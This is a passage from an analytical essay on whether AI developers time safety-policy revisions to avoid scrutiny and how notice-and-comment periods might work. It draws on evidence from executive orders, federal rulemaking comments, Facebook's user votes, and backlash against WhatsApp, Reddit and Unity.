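The best evidence that presidents timed their orders deliberately is that the orders coincided with busy news from predictable events, such as elections and sport, but not from surprises. Major earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings, which occurred on 286 days, also filled the newscasts, but presidents were no more likely than usual to sign orders around them. If orders and busy news had merely tended to occur together, the same pattern should have appeared with surprises.

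The tactic also seems to work, at least for orders that would have made the news. Five extra minutes of news pressure cut the airtime for executive orders by about 75 per cent around the day of signing, though it had no clear effect on whether they got any airtime at all. When the opposing party controlled Congress, coverage of orders was associated with a rise of 0.7 points in the president's disapproval rating. But the newscasts covered only about 1.4 per cent of orders, so most had little coverage to crowd out. The same may be true of many small revisions to AI policies.

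Djourelova and Durante took their measure of news pressure from Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), who studied how the American government responded to about 5,000 natural disasters. They found that it was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with unrelated news such as the Olympic Games. Governments can't choose when natural disasters happen, so competing news can change what a government does even when deliberate timing is impossible. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) used the measure to test for deliberate timing, and found that Israeli military attacks were more likely on the day before predictable events dominated American news. Their result and the one on executive orders are better evidence of deliberate timing than most of the earnings studies, because planners could have known about the competing news and coincidence would not favour predictable events.

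### The dates of AI policy changes

Anthropic's change log lists nine dates up to July 2026, one for the original Responsible Scaling Policy and eight for revisions. All nine fall between Monday and Thursday. OpenAI dated *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which among other changes moved persuasion risks out of the framework, to a Tuesday. Counting the next new or upgraded version of a developer's leading model as a major release gives these gaps:

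| Policy | Date | Weekday | Next major release | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Tuesday | Claude 2.1, 21 November 2023 | 63 |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tuesday | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Monday | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| OpenAI revision | 15 April 2025 | Tuesday | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
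| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Wednesday | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Tuesday | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Thursday | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Wednesday | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Tuesday | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Wednesday | – | – |

None of these nine dates is a Friday, which does not fit the idea of a Friday news dump but is only weak evidence against deliberate timing. If Anthropic had picked a working day at random each time, it would have missed Friday all nine times about 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹). In deHaan and colleagues' data, only 7.6 per cent of companies' earnings announcements came on a Friday, and at that rate nine misses in a row would happen about half the time. The log also gives effective dates, which may be later than publication, and no times of day, so an evening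 release remains possible. If busy days lower attention, a developer could avoid more scrutiny by publishing on a crowded Tuesday than on a quiet Friday.

The gaps between policy revisions and the next model release are more suggestive. Anthropic released or upgraded its leading model six times from November 2023 to May 2025, on average once every 110 days. A revision on a random day would have had about a 7 per cent chance (8/110) of coming within eight days of the next release, yet two of its three revisions in that period did. If the timing were random, at least two of the three would fall that close to a release only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

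That figure deserves little weight. The eight-day limit was chosen after looking at the gaps, and the result depends on counting the October 2024 upgrade, which kept the old model's name. Without it, only one of the three gaps is short, and chance would produce at least one short gap about one time in six. OpenAI's one-day gap is also striking, because from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3, about eight weeks passed between launches of systems that the company reported on under the framework. But a single case that stands out because of its short gap can't show a habit.

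In 2026, a short gap between a policy revision and a model release would be little evidence that Anthropic timed them together. Its policy versions came 27 to 43 days apart, so any model released between 24 February and 8 July would have been within 21 days of one.

Even if the short gaps in 2024 and 2025 were not chance, Anthropic and OpenAI need not have been hiding anything. Cotton-Barratt's argument about late changes predicts the same clustering, because developers tend to test a new model shortly before they release it. Telling concealment from necessity would require comparing loosenings with tightenings, since a company that wanted to hide its loosenings would publish them close to releases and its tightenings at quieter times. There are too few revisions to make that comparison, and several both loosened and tightened a policy.

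It is also unclear whether a model release hides a policy change. Djourelova and Durante excluded news about the orders to measure competition from unrelated stories. A release, by contrast, is news about the same company, and it gives reporters and critics a reason to read the rules that apply to the new model, as Anthropic's announcement of May 2025 apparently did for Greenblatt. But the few specialists who would notice an altered clause may be busy testing the model that week. Analysts similarly revise their forecasts more slowly when many companies report at once.

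### Timing under a notice rule

A developer subject to a notice period could still choose when to announce a change. If the length is fixed, the announcement date also sets the effective date, so a developer that wanted both to fall on quiet days would have to find two the right number of days apart. This is sometimes possible. With 30 days' notice, a change announced on 25 November takes effect on Christmas Day, and one announced on a Wednesday takes effect on a Friday. With 28 days' notice, both dates fall on the same weekday. If the rule sets only a minimum, the developer can also delay the effective date until a quiet day, so a fixed length leaves less room for this tactic.

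The findings on executive orders suggest a limit on how well this could work. Presidents timed their orders to the next day's news, and only when that news was predictable. A month ahead, a developer can predict holidays, elections and sports tournaments, but not most other news. It could release a model on the effective date to distract attention, though that might bring scrutiny back.

With a notice period, critics would also know the date of a change in advance and could prepare an article or letter for it. Under Anthropic's present rule, only the company knows when a revision is coming. A notice period would remove that advantage, even if the company could still choose the day.

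DellaVigna and Pollet's results also bear on how long the notice period should be. Investors who missed Friday news did not catch up the following Monday. Most of the extra price movement appeared only after about 30 trading days, or six weeks, perhaps because later news about the same company made them look again. If critics catch up at that speed, a 30-day notice period would end too early, while a 90-day one would leave them several weeks to object. Critics may take longer or never catch up, because they usually don't lose money by missing news, as investors do. This slow response is a reason to prefer a longer period, and the decay curves gave little reason to fear one.

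The timing of an announcement probably matters less than how quickly attention fades afterwards. On the measures that deHaan and colleagues used, bad timing reduced attention to an announcement by at most 30 per cent, and drug alerts issued on Fridays received up to two-thirds fewer articles. Page views, by contrast, fall by about 99 per cent within a month even after a well-covered event. The exception is a change so minor that it would get only one or two articles at best. Announcing it on a bad day could leave it with none, and a reporter looking into the policy on the effective date would then have no earlier story to find.

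## Who responds when the public is invited to comment?

Page views and news articles show how many people noticed something, but comments are a better guide to what a developer might face during a notice period, because each one comes from somebody who took the trouble to write. In 2025, Cotton-Barratt suggested a comment period for AI safety frameworks. American federal agencies have had to offer one on most of their new rules since 1946.

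### How notice and comment works

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and let anyone send in "data, views, or arguments". It posts the comments in an online file called a docket and must consider the relevant points before it finishes the rule, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure.

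In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must also consider and respond to significant comments. Courts had long treated this as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, but *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a Yale Law Journal article, notes that the Court described it as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. Someone who sues over a rule can therefore ask a court to reject it because the agency ignored a serious objection. An agency can answer ten thousand identical letters in one paragraph but may need several pages for one letter that exposes an error. It can reject a commenter's request if it explains why.

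The Act also generally requires an agency to publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but it exempts rules that relieve a restriction. The delay mainly gives companies time to comply, which they don't need when a restriction is relaxed. Critics of AI developers want nearly the opposite, a delay before loosened policies take effect, so that objectors have time to respond.

### How many people write, and who they are

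The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021) reports that a proposed rule typically gets a few dozen comments, and in every year from 2005 to 2020 most proposed rules on the main federal comment website drew fewer than ten.

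A few dockets with very large numbers of comments pull the average far above this. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, an average of about 1,400 for each of 30,365 dockets. But 25 million of them went to a single Federal Communications Commission (FCC) docket on net neutrality. Without that docket, the average is about 570, still many times the typical number. The EPA's earlier Clean Power Plan, a 2014 proposal to cut carbon emissions from power stations, drew over 4 million comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends mass commenting.

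Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe earlier research that found a huge gap between comments from individuals and those from organisations. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups sent very long ones, apparently to build a record for later lawsuits. Spangher and colleagues used language models to label comments and found somewhat more expertise than the earlier research had. About 30 per cent of all comments, and nearly one in ten from individuals, had technical content. Industry wrote mostly about costs and law firms mostly about legal authority, while the most common subject for labour unions was safety.

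A rule with many comments may still get few on any one provision. Provisions that drew any comment received 7.8 on average, but the median was two. If safety frameworks followed this pattern, a loosened clause that drew any objections would typically draw about two.

### Whether comments change rules

In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), almost all of 52 offices at 10 agencies reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. Officials have an obvious reason to say this, so the rules themselves are better evidence.

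Spangher and colleagues compared comments with proposed and final texts. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency then modified, the final rule contained some of the commenter's wording 11 per cent of the time and a paraphrase another 12 per cent. For provisions that the agency added, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. A human check confirmed 80 per cent of the direct borrowing cases. These percentages exclude comments on provisions that didn't change, so the average comment has less influence than they suggest. An agency may also have planned a change before anyone asked for it.

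Getting an agency to respond to a comment is much easier than getting it to change a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court while keeping control of the policy.

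Researchers have disagreed about whether taking part in the process gives businesses disproportionate influence. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the literature, Golden (1998) and other early studies found little evidence that it does, while Yackee and Yackee (2006) and related work, which drew on more data, found that businesses do have disproportionate influence.

### Form letters and detailed comments

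Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation writes a letter and its supporters send it in with few or no changes. They found 1,049 campaigns on 22 important EPA rules proposed from 2012 onwards and finished by January 2017. They compared the campaigns with a sample of 417 comments that companies and associations had sent under their own names. They treated these comments as the detailed ones, following Cuéllar (2005), who had found such groups to be regular sources of legal and technical information.

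The EPA mentioned about 80 per cent of organisations' comments, and about the same share of campaigns, at least once in its published responses. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. Balla and colleagues also checked whether the rules had moved in the direction that commenters wanted, using up to five features of each rule, such as how many companies it covered and how strict its limits were. The change in the final rule matched the request on 42 per cent of the relevant features for organisations and 26 per cent for campaigns. For more than half of all comments, the change matched the request on none of the relevant features.

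The EPA may have favoured the organisations' comments because most came from industry, rather than because they were detailed, and Balla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate the two explanations. The companies and industries that the EPA was regulating sent 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, and industry's comments more often asked for leniency. Environmental groups, unions and others who wanted strict rules ran 68 per cent of the campaigns. In one of the study's three statistical models, the gap between organisations and campaigns was no longer significant. People who object to a weaker AI safety policy would be on the same side as the environmental groups, so they can't assume that a detailed letter would get them the results that industry got.

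Other evidence more clearly suggests that the quality of a comment matters. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress on rules proposed from 2010 to 2022 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. The commission responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others. This comparison avoids the problem in the EPA data because all the commenters were politicians.

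Large numbers of comments can still matter as a sign of what voters want. In 2014 the FCC proposed letting internet providers sell companies faster access. Mass campaigns opposed the idea, and the FCC changed its proposal in line with most of the comments. An EPA rule on which waters federal law protects drew over a million comments, 87 per cent of them supportive, and the EPA went ahead with it. But the EPA had wanted that rule anyway, so the FCC case is better evidence that large numbers of comments can change a policy.

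### The net neutrality repeal

Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. In 2017 the FCC, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal them. Almost 22 million comments arrived before the deadline and another 3 million afterwards, according to ACUS. Only about 6 per cent were unique.

The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on net neutrality were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal. They paid marketing firms more than $4 million, but Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), a summary of the findings, adds that investigators had no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a college student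 in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Without the fakes, about 4 million comments remain, still roughly 100,000 times the typical response to a proposed rule. But by November 2017, before the FCC voted, journalists and researchers knew that many comments were fake, which made it easier to dismiss the genuine ones. Fortune (2017) reported that the FCC had refused to cooperate with New York's investigation. The attorney general published her findings in May 2021, more than three years after the vote.

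The FCC cited few individual comments in its reply. Unusually, it cited them by identification number, and Handan-Nader had earlier used these numbers to match about 1,200 pairs of comments and responses. Spangher and colleagues found roughly nine times as many matches with a different method, since agencies often answer a group of similar comments without naming any. Even that total is a tiny fraction of the 25 million comments.

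On 14 December 2017 the FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal its net neutrality rules. The repeal took effect on 11 June 2018, so one of the largest public protests any agency had faced was followed by something like a notice period of almost six months. But the comment period had closed in August 2017, so the comments can't show how many ordinary people still cared the following June.

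Most objectors still active by then were organised. More than twenty attorneys general had sued, as had companies including Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On 16 May the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. This is consistent with objections becoming fewer and more forceful over time, but neither the lawsuits nor the Senate vote stopped the repeal from taking effect.

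In October 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but rejected the agency's general ban on state net neutrality laws. The court also told the FCC to reconsider three matters, including public safety, which local governments had raised in their comments. On public safety, a few specific comments achieved more than millions of general ones, but only because the FCC was legally required to address them and a court could enforce that duty.

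### Facebook's comment-and-vote rule

The nearest corporate case is Facebook's rule, used from 2009 to 2012, for changing its terms and privacy policy. Facebook published a proposed change and invited comments. If it received more than 7,000 substantive comments, all users could vote. The result bound the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part, as DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) explains.

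Facebook held three votes, and none came near the threshold:

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | about 600,000 | 0.3% | About 75% chose the new terms, which Facebook accepted |
| June 2012 | about 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | Facebook did not follow the vote |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% chose the old terms, and Facebook adopted the new ones |

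Facebook waived its turnout threshold in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that its general counsel also said Facebook would lower the threshold. The threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end users' votes on its policies and to share their information with companies it owned, such as Instagram. The proposals drew more than 20,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot, which triggered a one-week vote on them. Facebook emailed users and posted notices in their news feeds, but about 300 million people would have had to take part for the result to bind the company. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center,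 a campaign group, had objected that the threshold and the one-week window were hard to meet. Schrage (2012) announced the result for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* the day after voting closed, and the new policies took effect that day.

Facebook said it ended the votes because the system had rewarded the number of comments over their quality, according to Agence France-Presse's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). The criticism is fair, since 7,000 short complaints could force a vote and one excellent letter could not, but Facebook had designed the trigger itself. Schrage also wrote that the comments had led to clarifications, including new language on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates. The 589,141 votes against the changes, however, did not stop them.

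A developer should not copy Facebook's threshold. If users can't realistically reach a threshold, the company can treat nearly everyone's silence as permission, and low turnout makes the objectors look unimportant. Facebook's 2012 changes affected the personal data of a billion people, yet fewer than one in a thousand voted. A change to one clause about testing AI models would probably interest a much smaller share.

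### Consultations on AI

Tran and colleagues found 40 US federal dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets drew 13,698 comments, an average of about 340 each. The researchers removed 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and unusable attachments. That left 2,664 comments, or about 67 per docket.

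Some of the duplicates show how a mass campaign works. In separate letters, an animation artist and a small business owner told nearly the same life story and made the same complaint about AI companies and copyright. Both may have been sincere, but the government received only one argument from them.

Companies sent 709 of the 2,664 longer comments, more than any other type of respondent. The rest came from trade associations, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies and individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did. The groups most likely to criticise a developer's weaker safety policy therefore also tend to document their claims more thoroughly. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the sources influenced officials.

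The average of 67 is probably higher than a developer's safety policy would get. It covers only dockets that led to a government response, and companies and campaigners have more reason to write to a government because it can make rules that apply to everyone. But the two-page minimum may exclude some of the most useful comments, since a critic could need only half a page to show that a developer has weakened a test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises outsiders time to write even half a page before a change takes effect.

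### What a handful of readers can do

Most rules draw a few dozen comments or fewer, and a typical provision that draws any gets two. Fake and copied letters can outnumber the genuine ones, and a company can hold a vote, lose it by a wide margin and go ahead the next day. This could be taken as evidence that comment periods don't work. The number of comments is far too small to show that the public has agreed to a policy.

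A safety framework may not need many commenters, though. Its clauses are technical, and once one competent reader has pointed out a weakened threshold, hundreds more letters about it would add little information. The Securities and Exchange Commission's responses and the appeals court's ruling on public safety both suggest that a comment's content can matter more than how many people send it. Two dozen specialists who read every revision would probably find more errors than a million people who signed a letter.

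Finding an error in a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Agencies answer detailed comments partly because a court may reject the rule if they don't. A company usually has no such duty, and may ignore an expert letter as easily as a form letter. Even a body that asks for comments may already have decided. In 2026 the council that accredits American law schools repealed its diversity standard, Standard 206, although most commenters had asked it not to. Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor, told a reporter he doubted that the council had sincerely considered the comments, according to Stanford Law School's *Do Notice and Comment Periods’ Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026).

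A few competent readers are therefore probably enough when a developer is unsure and wants to get the policy right, the situation Cotton-Barratt described. When the developer has already decided, critics also need something that puts more pressure on the company than an unanswered letter, such as press coverage, a lawsuit or resignations. Most of these depend on people outside the small group that reads the text.

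Unlike ordinary attention, comments don't fade. A letter in a public docket is still there, unchanged, on the effective date, and a reporter or a judge can find it years later, as the appeals court did with the comments on public safety. A developer could get much of this benefit by publishing every comment and promising to answer the significant ones before a weakened policy takes effect. No court would enforce the promise as it stands, and the developer could weaken it in the next revision.

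## What happened when companies announced an unpopular change in advance?

A company with no legal duty to answer its critics may still back down if a protest harms it enough. WhatsApp, Reddit and Unity, a maker of software for building video games, each announced an unpopular change at least a month before it was due to take effect, and each faced a large protest. They probably gave notice because some customers had to act before the date, for example by accepting new terms or budgeting for a fee. But outsiders also learned of the change and its date in advance, as they would under a notice rule for AI safety policies.

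### WhatsApp's privacy terms

WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging app, announced a new privacy policy on 6 January 2021 and gave users until 8 February to review it (Chua, 2021, *WhatsApp extends initial Feb. 8 deadline*). The dispute was about sharing data with Facebook's other companies. A 2016 update had let existing users opt out of sharing data for advertising, but in 2021 they had to accept the new terms or lose the app (The Indian Express, *WhatsApp complies with directions on data sharing*).

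Many users tried other apps within days. Signal, a rival known for privacy, had 17.8 million downloads from 5 to 12 January, up from 285,000 the week before, DW reported. Downloads of another rival, Telegram, doubled to 15.7 million. On 15 January, nine days after the announcement, WhatsApp abandoned the February date. *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals* (Vanian, 2021) linked the delay to these departures.

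WhatsApp blamed misinformation for the backlash against its privacy update. In *Giving More Time For Our Recent Update* (2021), it said that the update did not expand its ability to share data with Facebook, and that people would have until 15 May to review the policy at their own pace. DW pointed out in *WhatsApp delays privacy changes after backlash* (2021) that WhatsApp had postponed the policy without offering to change it.

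Downloads of WhatsApp's rivals soon fell. Chan (2021), in *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline*, counted 50.6 million Signal downloads in January, a little more than 7 million in February and 2.8 million in April. April downloads averaged about 93,000 a day, which was 4 per cent of the rate in the peak week but still more than twice the rate just before the announcement. Telegram's April downloads were slightly lower than a year earlier.

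Downloads are an imperfect measure of protest, because someone who moved to Signal in January had no reason to download it again in April. The damage to WhatsApp is also hard to measure. It had 172.3 million new installations from January to April, which was 43 per cent fewer than a year earlier but still more than either rival. Installations had already started falling in 2020, which Chan thought might be due to the pandemic.

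WhatsApp withdrew its penalties for refusing the policy in stages during May. On 7 May it said that it would not delete anyone's account when the policy took effect on 15 May, and that most users who had received the new terms had accepted them, NDTV reported. It still planned to restrict features after several weeks for people who refused. On 24 May The Next Web (2021) reported that WhatsApp "currently" had no plans for such restrictions, after discussions with authorities and privacy experts. By 28 May the company had dropped the word "currently" and said it would not limit the app for people who had not yet accepted, according to Android Central's *WhatsApp backtracks, won't limit functionality if you don't accept new policy*.

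By then, regulators in Germany had tried to block the policy, and India's Competition Commission had opened an investigation in March, while the policy was still on hold. WhatsApp argued in court that the dispute was about privacy, not competition, but the Delhi High Court let the investigation continue in April 2021 and again in August 2022. The commission eventually fined WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, 213.14 crore (about 2.1 billion) rupees. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*.

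At a hearing in February 2026, India's Supreme Court said it would not allow the exploitation of Indian users' personal data (Onmanorama, 2026). Later that month, WhatsApp promised to give users more control over whether it shares their data with other Meta companies (Thyagarajan, *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*). It said it would do so by 16 March 2026, within the appeal tribunal's deadline but more than five years after the announcement. The main appeals were still undecided.

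### Reddit's charges for data access

In April 2023 the discussion site Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which outside programs use to read and post on the site. Its chief executive said that AI companies had been training language models on Reddit comments for free. From 1 July, heavy users would pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests, which would put several independent mobile apps out of business. The best known, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users. In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) followed the users of six such apps through the protest against the change and for five months afterwards.

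The protest built over several weeks and peaked on 12 June, 19 days before the change took effect, when volunteer moderators closed almost 7,000 forums to the public. Closures continued on and off through the rest of June, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), a study based on an experiment running on Reddit at the time. App developers and moderators probably needed time to work out the cost and agree on a date, which is consistent with objection building during a notice period.

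Waltenberger and colleagues attribute the protest mainly to moderators, though Apollo's developer also took a leading role. Moderators could close a forum to everyone, including members with no opinion about the charges, so the number of closed forums is a much better measure of how many moderators were angry than of how many users were.

Protest returned when the change took effect, though mostly as people leaving the site. Waltenberger and colleagues identified 9,125 people who had posted in the apps' own forums. Of these, 331 made their last comment on 30 June, compared with about six on an average day over the previous six months. Comments from the whole group also surged in the week before. People came back then because their apps were about to stop working.

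On an average day, 22 per cent fewer of these app users were active from August to November than from February to May. The fall was 45 per cent among those who had publicly threatened to leave, so roughly half of them apparently didn't carry out the threat. The charges may not explain the whole decline, because the study had no comparison group of similar users who kept their apps, and a few people were already leaving every day before the protest.

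Reddit kept to its decision, and the departures seem to have done it little harm. The ten forums most popular with app users averaged about 127,200 active users a day before the protest and 126,700 afterwards, a difference well within normal variation. The independent apps didn't show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit lost no advertising income when their users left, and gained some from every user who switched to its official app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate the gain at $16 million to $18 million a year.

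Lemmy, a small rival site, grew from 1,385 active users in June to about 69,000 in July, then fell to about 32,000 in the following months. Searches for Mastodon, another rival network, more than tripled in the week after 1 July and soon returned to their earlier level. As with Signal, many people looked for alternatives when the dispute was most intense, and far fewer did a few weeks later.

### Unity's per-install fee

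Many game studios build their games with Unity's software. On 12 September 2023 (Steininger 2024, *Unity Kills The Runtime Fee*), the company announced that it would charge studios up to $0.20 each time someone installed one of their games, once the game had passed a certain threshold. The fee would start on 1 January 2024, 111 days later. Small studios and makers of free games couldn't predict what they would owe, because a free game may have many installations and little income.

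Studios objected immediately. Before the end of September, Unity had limited the fee to new games by customers on its two main paid plans and stopped requiring a charge for every installation, according to Hitmarker. It also apologised, according to GamesRadar's *A year later, Unity cancels its controversial Runtime Fee*. The new limits exempted many of the people with the most reason to protest, including hobbyists and students on the free plan, and the protest did not clearly revive when the fee started in January.

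Unity cancelled its Runtime Fee on 12 September 2024, a year after announcing it and more than eight months after it was due to take effect. In *A message to our community*, the new chief executive, Bromberg (2024), wrote that the company could not pursue its mission "in conflict with our customers". Unity raised its subscription prices instead (Video Games Chronicle, *Unity has cancelled its controversial Runtime Fee*, 2024), so studios' bills became more predictable but not necessarily smaller. According to Uzel's *Unity to Scrap Runtime Fee* (2024), the dispute contributed to the departure of Bromberg's predecessor, John Riccitiello, and another executive. The change of leadership may have made it easier to drop the fee, since Bromberg did not have to admit to a mistake of his own.

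Studios were still wary, and one user on Unity's forum asked whether such a fee could come back without warning. Another quoted in reply the company's promise that developers could keep using their current version of the software under the terms they had already agreed to. In October Unity (2024) removed the fee from its terms and directed readers to a copy of them on GitHub, which keeps a history of every edit to a file. An AI developer could do the same with its safety policy at almost no cost, so that outsiders could find changes more easily.

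### When the companies gave way

The table counts days from each announcement.

| | WhatsApp | Reddit | Unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 6 January 2021 | April 2023 | 12 September 2023 |
| Effective date | 15 May 2021, moved from 8 February | 1 July 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| Gap | 33 days, extended to 129 | Two to three months | 111 days |
| Peak of protest | First week | 12 June, 19 days before the effective date | First days |
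| Attention over time | Signal downloads: 50.6 million in January, 7 million in February, 2.8 million in April | Almost 7,000 forums closed on 12 June, then intermittent closures until the end of June | Immediate backlash, but no regular measure |
| Around the effective date | Pressure from regulators | Second peak, with 331 of 9,125 app users leaving on 30 June | No clear revival |
| Who kept it going | Regulators and courts | Moderators and app developers | Game studios |
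| Concessions | Day 9: postponement. Day 121: no deleted accounts. Days 138 to 142: no restricted features. After five years: more control over data in India | None on the main decision | By day 18: narrower fee. Day 366: cancellation |

Most of the concessions came either in the first three weeks or after the effective date. The only one shortly before the effective date was WhatsApp's promise, eight days ahead of its deadline, not to delete accounts. The notice period therefore seems to have mattered most at the start, when anger was greatest and companies could still change their plans easily. Critics who waited until the final week would probably have achieved less.

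The early concessions were also partial. WhatsApp changed the date but kept the policy, and Unity kept a fee that fewer people would have to pay. A company can use a concession like this to calm a protest while keeping most of what it wanted. Studios waited a year for the rest of what they had asked for, and WhatsApp's users in India waited five years for a choice about their data.

WhatsApp moved the deadline for accepting its new terms from February to May, which gave it time to outlast users' objections. It spent the extra months explaining the policy and reminding people to accept. Downloads of Signal, a rival app, fell by about 60 per cent between February and April, and by May most users who had seen the new terms had accepted them. Some may have found the explanation convincing, but others may have accepted only because they thought they would lose the app. The number of acceptances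 doesn't show how many users were in each group.

Regulators, however, benefited from the delay. India's Competition Commission opened its investigation after the original deadline had passed and before the policy took effect. The extra time was probably more convenient than necessary, since the Commission could investigate a policy already in force and continued to do so for years. Public protest had already weakened by 8 February, judging by February's downloads, which were only 14 per cent of January's.

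Customers who could leave had the most influence in the first weeks, and their influence depended on how much the company would lose if they left. Unity's customers were businesses that paid it directly and could choose different software for their next game. WhatsApp's users paid nothing, but the app is useful only if the people they want to reach also use it, so a large group leaving could lead others to follow. Reddit lost about a fifth of its active app users and had no financial reason to win them back.

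After the first weeks, regulators could keep up pressure more easily than users because they didn't have to keep millions of people interested. In WhatsApp's case, a few officials with legal powers did so long after the surge in downloads had ended. Regulators don't seem to have had any part in Unity's decision, so a protest doesn't always need them. Studios had a continuing reason to object because the fee could apply to each new game they planned.

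### How often companies concede to protest

These three cases are famous because many people protested, so they can't show how often an unpopular announcement leads to a concession. Research on boycotts covers a broader set of protests. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites earlier estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Kellogg Insight reports that in a later study of 210 boycotts, the company gave in about 22 per cent of the time.

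Two of the three companies, WhatsApp and Unity, conceded something in the first three weeks. If each company had a 22 to 25 per cent chance of doing so, at least two of the three would concede only about 12 to 16 per cent of the time. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but a high share of concessions is what we would expect if people mostly remember protests that worked.

Both boycott rates count only protests that were already prominent, and many loosened safety policies probably would not provoke a prominent protest. If, purely for illustration, one in ten did, and a quarter of those protests won a concession, developers would make concessions in 2.5 per cent of cases.

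Like Reddit, Twitter cut off independent apps. Waltenberger and colleagues point out that the decision drew press coverage but no notable action by users on the site. Reddit's moderators could close thousands of forums, which made their protest more forceful than most groups of customers could manage. Someone who looked only at Reddit would overestimate how readily people protest when a company takes away an app they like.

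A count of concessions also doesn't show their size. In one of King's examples, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota in 2001 over a television advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35 per cent more with minority businesses. Other concessions may be far smaller. And boycotts usually target something a company is already doing, while a company that has only announced a change can cancel it before anyone depends on it. Companies may therefore give way more often during a notice period than in a boycott, though nobody seems to have measured this.

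Press coverage seems to be a large part of why boycotts work. King's earlier research, summarised in the 2011 article, found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. That article studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that they received more coverage when they had public demonstrations, celebrity support or backing from formal organisations. Companies with better reputations suffered less in the stock market at first but attracted more coverage. An AI developer known for caution might likewise attract more attention than its competitors for weakening a safety policy in the same way.

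Customers' behaviour seems to matter less than media coverage. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied store visits and card spending at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumer campaigns rarely succeeded and that shopping habits were hard to change, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company than customers do. A company may still give in to protect its reputation when its sales hold up, so these findings are compatible with a concession rate above one in five.

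According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has also suggested that a company may do better to "wait it out", because so many campaigns now compete for attention that a boycott may be in the news one day and gone the next. A developer could do the same during a notice period. Page views fell by about 99 per cent in a month, so the wait might be short.

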